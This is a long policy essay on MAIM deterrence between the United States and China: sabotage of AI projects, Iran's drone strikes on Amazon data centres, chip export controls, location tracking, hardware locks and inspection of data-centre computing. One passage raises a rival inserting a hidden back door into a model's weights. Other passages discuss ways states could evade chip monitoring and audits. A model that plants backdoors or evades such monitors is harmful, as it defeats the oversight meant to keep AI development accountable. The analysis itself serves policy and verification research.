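Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise an objection to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American think tank RAND. They argue that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja, a colleague at his centre, quote this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to MAIM's critics.

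Suppose a state's AI project will succeed unless someone sabotages it, success is worth 100, and sabotage would waste an investment of 10. The state is better off continuing unless sabotage is more than 91% likely to work. If the attacker also threatens punishment that raises the total loss from failure to 100, a 50% chance is enough to deter the state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, makes the same point without numbers in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It doubts that sabotage alone can reliably deny a rival success, and concludes that MAIM would have to rely on threats against other targets, with a much greater risk of war.

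Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair point, but slowing a rival is a more modest aim than deterring it.

### Seeing a rival's progress

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress, because chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch but may be poor measures of it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than leading American models cost. It credited its success partly to better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. Officials who had served under Biden and Trump said that the release surprised them.

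A government could see a threat that isn't there or miss one that is. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and assumes it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new way of building models, and the United States does nothing. A rival's work may also be spread over many laboratories, and breakthroughs may come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret them. A government that expects its rival to panic also has a reason to attack first.

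A spy who can tell how advanced a rival's model is may also be able to steal the methods behind it. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States. Security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies work under a government with far more freedom to monitor people within its borders. The United States does learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish.

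Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would spy on each other and consider attacks even without MAIM, and that MAIM at least encourages them to talk and accept inspections. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger, but a government that announces it may attack also gives its rival a stronger reason to hide its AI work.

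MIRI points out a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper expects the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to open their projects to inspection, but a state needs some of the information from those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage could provide this information at first. That may be enough for China, because American laboratories have poor security, but it is less reassuring for the United States.

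### The missing threshold

Even with perfect information about a rival's AI project, a state would still have to judge when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event, but AI research becomes more automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because each step may be too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that users can keep improving a model after training, so its developer may not know what it will eventually be able to do.

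Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line for sabotage at an intelligence recursion, in which large numbers of AI systems do research without people. Critics think this is very late. Hendrycks and Khoja quote David Abecassis, who warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They say that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has seen a recursion, so both estimates are guesses. Attacking earlier would give rivals more time, but it would mean bombing a project that might be years from success or might never succeed.

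Proponents also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone, and a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, whereas a laboratory automating another tenth of its research might go unnoticed.

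Hendrycks and Khoja say that if verbal warnings fail, a state can use a small attack to warn its rival that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM does not depend on the rival knowing who attacked it. These claims are hard to combine, because an anonymous attack may delay a project, but the rival can't easily recognise it as a warning. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, and engineers who find a corrupted run may blame a software bug or the wrong country.

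In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr questions whether there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and often to take years to produce a military advantage. If he is right, the lack of a threshold is less worrying because no single project would justify a war. But he accepts that governments may act on their fears even if they are wrong.

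### Bunkers, backups and Stuxnet

A government that expects sabotage can bury its data centres or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many while the most advanced training depends on a few very large sites, but MAIM would weaken as training spread out.

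Successfully protecting AI projects could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile attacks. They would then have to choose between accepting a rival's project and risking a major war.

A model's weights are harder to destroy than buildings because developers save copies. After an attack during training, they can usually go back to the last good copy. Once training is finished, a single copy in another country preserves the result. Destroying chips would limit how many copies the owner could run but would not erase the model. The most useful attack may therefore be to make the owner distrust the weights. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could insert a hidden back door into an American model,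 or merely claim to have done so. The Pentagon might then hesitate to use the model in weapons.

The best historical test of delay by sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010 and most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It entered the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. MIRI says it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A plant that loses 11% of its machines needs about 12% longer to do the same work, so a year's enrichment would take about thirteen and a half months. This estimate leaves out the time Iran spent looking for the fault, which would lengthen the delay, and the machines it replaced, which would shorten it.

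The Stuxnet cyberattack somewhat delayed Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war, but it did not settle the dispute. Iran went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its enrichment sites. If a rival's AI project survives the milder attacks on the escalation ladder of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), its opponent could likewise have to choose between stronger attacks and giving up.

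MIRI expects a similar worm to do less damage to an AI project, because the chips may differ between sites and belong to different companies, and operators can switch off the power if they notice something wrong. In the tabletop exercises its essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. There were only a few games, and the effects of sabotage depended largely on the players' assumptions.

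Delay might matter more for AI than it did for uranium. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months. Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about four months in some recent government tests of hacking ability. If the gap in other fields is similar, a six-month delay could let China catch up.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Missile and drone strikes are harder to hide than covert sabotage, which may never become public. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that, according to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

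Amazon divides its UAE operation among three zones with separate power and cooling, so it can keep running if one fails. The drones knocked out two, which affected customers of banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service. Amazon said that putting out the fires had also caused water damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026).

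Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. Presumably they had no copy elsewhere, whereas an AI developer would probably keep copies of a valuable model in more than one place. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and media linked to the Iranian state also claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but they had an obvious interest in exaggerating.

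These strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. A state much weaker than China disabled several for months, and precautions against accidents did not protect them from a coordinated attack. But the targets were general cloud facilities in small neighbouring countries, and hitting a well-defended site in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be much harder.

Iran's data-centre strikes provide very little evidence about deterrence. The Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there, not because anyone was building superintelligence. Amazon declined to comment. Iran was also already under attack, so it could expect little extra retaliation for hitting a data centre, which means *R* in the inequality was close to zero. A war over something else, such as Taiwan, might similarly make China or the United States more willing to attack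 the other's AI projects.

The disruption to banks also shows how hard it would be to confine an attack to AI. Remote sites built only for training would help, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest, but companies also use large data centres to serve ordinary customers.

### Why MAIM is not MAD

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country under attack can usually tell who launched the missiles and can expect enough of its own weapons to survive to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state sabotaging an AI project could count on anything so reliable. Mazarr says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War was relatively stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

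Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to depend on retaliation. A state attacks because it sees a dangerous project, and they compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison makes MAIM look easier than it would be, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both could. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader would have to weigh that danger before sabotaging an American laboratory, and might be deterred from carrying out the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

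*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In its nuclear model, a first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. With π = 0.1, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 9,100. If *D* doubles, the threshold rises to 18,100, so the attacker has more reason to hold back when a failed attack would do more damage.

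In the paper's model of an AI race, the size of a global disaster, *D*, does not affect whether a state waits, because the model assumes that one state's restraint does nothing to prevent the disaster. In the models by Roussel and colleagues, both sides can pause, and the race stops if the disaster would be bad enough. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to give a state a reason to wait by threatening to sabotage its project, but the threat has no effect if the state doesn't believe it.

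Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States is ahead. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to cause a six-month delay, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39%. Delaney takes MAIM seriously but thinks it more likely to fail than to work.

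### Resilience or an earlier limit

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and defend their own so that an attack would achieve little. He would also strengthen hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-assisted attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War.

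Protecting AI projects against sabotage would reduce the temptation to strike first, and better defences for power grids would help against attackers of any kind. But this protection would also shield reckless projects. That risk is probably tolerable if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. If a rival is close to a decisive advantage, however, its opponents will have lost their less violent means of stopping it.

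MIRI would instead keep the threat but apply it earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Other states could see these activities more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and would have more time to respond. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI long before they knew whether a particular project was dangerous.

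## Tracking where AI chips are

Many proposals for restraining AI, including MIRI's, rely on chips because governments can count them more easily than copies of a model's weights. For now, the United States sets most of the limits on chips by itself, through export rules aimed mainly at China. China has not agreed to these rules, so they work only to the extent that Washington can stop Chinese customers from obtaining chips or using chips in other countries.

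### Few makers, large numbers

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and only a few companies can make their essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies can find out how many chips exist and who first bought them.

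Large training runs also need a lot of chips. The number is

$$N = \frac{C}{r \times u \times t}$$

where *C* is the total FLOP, *r* is a chip's top speed in FLOP per second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a top speed of 10^15, about that of Nvidia's H100, at 40% use. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs about 3,200 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power for 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), which gives the last column below.

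| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW |

The largest training run in the table needs huge buildings and a power station's worth of electricity, while the smallest needs only a few shipping containers. A state can also use fewer chips by running them for longer. The 10^25 run needs only about 790 chips if it lasts a year instead of 90 days.

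### American export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship them to about 40 countries and, anywhere in the world, to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed in May that the requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

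The government has also loosened the rules. In January 2026 it began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. Its previous policy was to presume refusal, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The text in the Federal Register capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. This cap is generous. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could send 100,000 to China, enough for about 31 training runs of 10^25 FLOP every 90 days. However, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

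Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

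On 16 November BIS released a rule to stop this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know, or have reason to know, that it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or the other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used above, 750 chips would take a little over a year to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit is therefore fairly strict for training large models, but 750 chips are plenty for adapting a published model or running hacking software.

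The rule counts digitally linked data centres together. It also covers non-Chinese customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Separately, exporters need licences for nearly all advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

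Enforcement will depend heavily on data centres knowing who their customers are. BIS sensibly treats a data centre's failure to provide this information as a warning sign, but a shell company with a plausible owner may still pass. BIS will also judge applications case by case, so it can grant exceptions at its discretion.

### How many chips have leaked

Smugglers have also physically moved chips to China. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025 American prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to send Nvidia processors worth more than $160 million there. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than the 10^25 run needs. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports smuggling to Russia too.

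The prosecutions give a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, since they cover only people who were charged. Public records also give a very rough maximum. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into, but the number of smuggled chips could still be anywhere from several thousand to several hundred thousand.

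Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. Singh's source is a social media post, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the companies could have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

BIS has too few staff to follow chips through long chains of dealers in several countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls stopping the smuggling almost impossible with the agency's present resources. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, American authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments, but only in ones they already considered suspicious.

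Politics can hinder enforcement even when officials have a suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is under scrutiny over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. It says it complies with the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department had not done so, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. The November rule was issued in BIS's name, but BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, perhaps because Commerce had not acted.

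### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring exporters to keep track of chips after they leave the country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way of detecting whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it was not yet law on 4 December.

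The same bill is due to include two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's actions support his account, though, because by then it was already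 offering software that does much of the required tracking.

NVIDIA (2026) launched the software, Fleet Intelligence, in May to help data centres monitor their chips. It is free and works with the company's last three generations of AI chips, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. At first it was nearly useless against smuggling because, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, operators could decline to install it.

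On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also send people to check shipments. But 100,000 is only about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, and the announcement doesn't cover foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds.

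The act may also be weaker than its sponsors hope. The version a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its requirements and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move anything incriminating off the site first. The text does not rule out surprise visits, so the effectiveness of the audits will depend largely on how the department runs them.

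### What signal delay can prove

CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains that each Nvidia chip has a digital certificate from the factory. The chip uses it to sign readings such as its temperature, power use and network delay, which software then sends to Nvidia. The chips have no satellite navigation receivers, but the signature shows which chip the readings came from, and the delay gives some idea of where it is.

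The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it. If the answer takes *t* seconds, then the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to go both ways. An answer after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

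A slow answer proves much less. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km of the server, an area that includes Singapore and much of China. Networks are often slow for innocent reasons, and an operator can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a trusted server, but can't show that it is in a forbidden country. It works best with many servers close to the data centres and poorly near a border.

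The check also depends on the certificate's secret key staying inside the chip, since another device with the key could answer in its place. It doesn't show Nvidia who is using the chip. A GPU in Malaysia will pass even while a company in Beijing trains a model on it, which is why the November rule covers customers as well as locations.

The hardest cases are chips that stop responding. If 1% of 100,000 monitored chips do so each month because of faults, repairs or network trouble, inspectors have 1,000 to explain. Among them, 320 stolen chips, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, could easily go unnoticed. Site visits can establish which chips are missing, but only if somebody pays for them and the host country lets the inspectors in.

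### Registries, satellites and electricity meters

None of these American controls requires China's consent. Some other ways of tracking chips could be part of an agreement that both sides accept. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: getting new chips into monitored facilities, finding chips that are already hidden, and stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules. They think that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become impossible.

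Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. In principle, inspectors could compare the makers' shipping records with each owner's declaration and then check a sample of serial numbers. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.32% are missing (320 out of 100,000), inspectors need to check about 935 for the same chance, which is quite practical. But sampling can't reveal chips that nobody declared. Iraq exploited the same gap when IAEA inspectors checked its uranium.

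No international registry of AI chips exists, but parts of one do, including Nvidia's monitoring and Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, however. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Great powers may be more reluctant to disclose such information, because an enemy could use a precise list of their data centres to choose targets, and Iran has already attacked data centres.

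Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs large cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of that size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a single container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a trial program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency could probably do better.

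Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government also needs the local utility's help, or a spy inside it, to see the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests combining these methods with customs data, financial records and whistleblowers, so that one can make up for another's weakness. If satellites, power records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%. The real figure would be lower, because a state that hides a site well from satellites will probably hide it from the others too.

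These detection limits affect where governments could set a ceiling on training. A site with just under 10,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, could complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and reach 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's order, in less than ten months. Of the proposals that set a ceiling, one puts it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of spotting a secret run at 10^27, but little chance at 10^24 without a defector. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state is hiding its chips, others can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

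### Chips that need several signatures

A more ambitious idea is "offline licensing", which builds the limit into the chip. The chip would stop after a set amount of work unless its owner loaded a new licence. If a licence allowed 10^21 operations, a chip doing 4 × 10^14 a second would need a new one about every 29 days. A smuggled chip would be of little use after a month, wherever it was. But whoever issued the licences would have enormous power over everyone using the chips.

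"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" proposes sharing that power. A secure processor attached to the AI chip would check each job against agreed rules, and restricted work would need digital signatures from several parties. The parties could change the rules by signing an update, without replacing the hardware.

The lock's effect would depend on how many signatures the chip required. Requiring both Washington's and Beijing's would let either government halt the other's research. If one signature were enough, each would approve its own work and the lock would limit nobody. A neutral institution could hold a third key, with any two of the three required, so that a state could proceed over its rival's objection if the institution agreed. The two governments would then have to agree on who ran the institution, and either might suspect that its rival had influence there.

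The lock also has to resist tampering by an owner with a good laboratory and physical possession of the chip. Designers can make tampering difficult and hard to conceal, but a government that wants to break the lock can ruin many chips while it learns how. Inspectors would still have to examine the hardware from time to time. Old chips without built-in security would need some other kind of monitoring.

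The methods differ greatly in how close they are to use.

| Method | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | In force | Smuggling, hidden customers and changes of policy |
| Location check by signal delay | In use on part of Nvidia's fleet | Silence and slow answers are ambiguous |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Techniques exist; automated recognition is at the trial stage | Small or hidden sites |
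| International chip registry | Idea, with partial private and national records | Undeclared chips |
| Offline licensing | Published design | The issuer's power; tampering |
| Locks with several keys | Published design | Tampering; choosing who holds the keys |

### A lock can be a weapon

China already suspects that American chips contain such locks. In July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator cited American experts as saying Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door. But *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that, within days, a senior American official said the government was discussing software or physical changes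 to help track chips.

The suspicion is reasonable even if the charge was false. A country whose banks, hospitals and army depend on chips that Washington can turn off would be in a very weak position in a crisis. Fleet Intelligence can't turn chips off, and Nvidia publishes the code that runs on customers' machines, so customers can check what it collects. But a later update or a new law could change that. A lock in the hardware would let the US government shut down chips that a customer had already bought, much as its June export order cut off users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

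Locks also endanger the side that holds the keys. A spy or hacker who stole the keys might be able to disable large numbers of American data centres at once, which would be far more effective than most of the sabotage that the MAIM paper describes.

Locks that need keys from several states would answer part of the objection, because no state could change the rules alone. But a state could still refuse to sign when its signature was needed, and China would have to trust that the chip maker had not hidden a second lock that only Washington controlled. Giving Chinese engineers access to the design and letting them take apart chips chosen at random would help. American companies would strongly object, because this access would also help China make competing chips. So far the United States has chosen controls that it can impose alone, which gives China a strong reason to buy chips from somebody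 else.

### What compute limits miss

China's own chips are the largest gap. Chinese companies including Huawei design AI chips that Chinese factories can make, and an American location check will never cover them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build today, but China's factories operate openly, beyond the reach of American law. A treaty could bring in inspectors. Without one, Washington can only try to slow production by restricting chipmaking equipment, which is the purpose of the Match Act.

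Chips already in use without monitoring will remain a problem for years. Even a perfect system for tracking new chips would not cover those in Epoch AI's unexplained remainder, and a small part of that remainder would be enough to train a large model if one state has gathered it. These chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones, but better training methods will also let them produce more capable models. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a run that takes 32,000 chips now will take 4,000 in three years, and its power use will fall from 32 MW to 4 MW, below the level at which satellites reliably find data centres.

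Many weapons need very little computing power. Further training like ChatBIT's would take one AI chip about three hours, if each of the 100,000 records were 500 tokens (word fragments) long. A drone that recognises tanks can run a small model on the kind of cheap processor found in ordinary electronics. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and general-purpose processors from their analysis. A registry that included these chips would have to track billions of phones, laptops and games consoles.

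## Verifying what data centres compute

A rival can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. If two hostile states agreed on rules for their data centres, each would need a way to check the other's computations but would insist on keeping its own secret.

There is not yet a system for verifying what data centres compute. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even then. In June 2026, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more detailed design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He calls the paper a working draft and asks engineers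 to point out his mistakes.

Cankaya plans for a hard case in which the data centre's owner is a government working closely with its own companies, the inspecting government wants to steal the owner's secrets, and both governments employ some of the best hackers in the world.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose China is checking a data centre in Texas, while American inspectors do the same in China. The United States starts by declaring the chips in the building. Chinese inspectors then visit to count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification, inspectors could do this almost immediately with existing technology, as long as the host let them in. Finding undeclared chips is a separate job for chip tracking and intelligence agencies.

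Engineers then group the chips into sealed units, which might hold a few hundred each. They install a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, on every cable that connects a unit to the outside. The tap cuts the traffic into batches without interpreting it and calculates a hash of each batch. A hash is a short string of characters derived from the batch's contents. Changing a single character in the batch gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the batch.

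Only the hashes go to China. The Americans keep the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part of it was, such as an answer to a customer or a file download. If they alter the record later, it will no longer match the hash that China already holds. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because it ties the owner to one version of the data without revealing it.

The Americans also need to know that China's tap sends only hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives both governments the same signal, so the Americans can recompute each hash from their own copy of the traffic. American equipment also converts the tap's output from light to electricity and back before it leaves the building, which removes any message hidden in the light's timing or colour.

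Later, China picks a few hundred hashes at random and sends the list through a one-way link to an audit room inside the Texas data centre. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, including one that the United States trusts, one that China trusts and one that a third party trusts. The Americans must give these computers the traffic behind the chosen hashes, the model they say they used and the settings they ran it with.

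Each group of computers checks that the traffic matches the hashes, then reruns the work. If the Americans say that an approved model produced an answer, the computers give that model the same question and check whether it produces the same answer. Other software then looks for broken rules, such as training disguised as customer service or help with a forbidden weapon. The groups compare results and, if the results match, release a short verdict to both governments. When nothing is wrong, the verdict may contain only the hashes they checked.

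If the Americans can't produce the traffic, or it doesn't match the hash, they fail the inspection. If a rerun gives a different answer, they may have lied about the model, or an engineer may have recorded a setting wrongly. If the three groups of computers produce different results from one another, no verdict is released until somebody finds out why.

### Getting the same answer twice

Rerunning a model exactly is hard because computers round off after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and a tiny difference can change the next word the model produces. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the machine was handling at once. Cankaya wants the owner to record these details so that another computer can imitate the original arithmetic. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model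 from Alibaba, but his program is slow and nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models.

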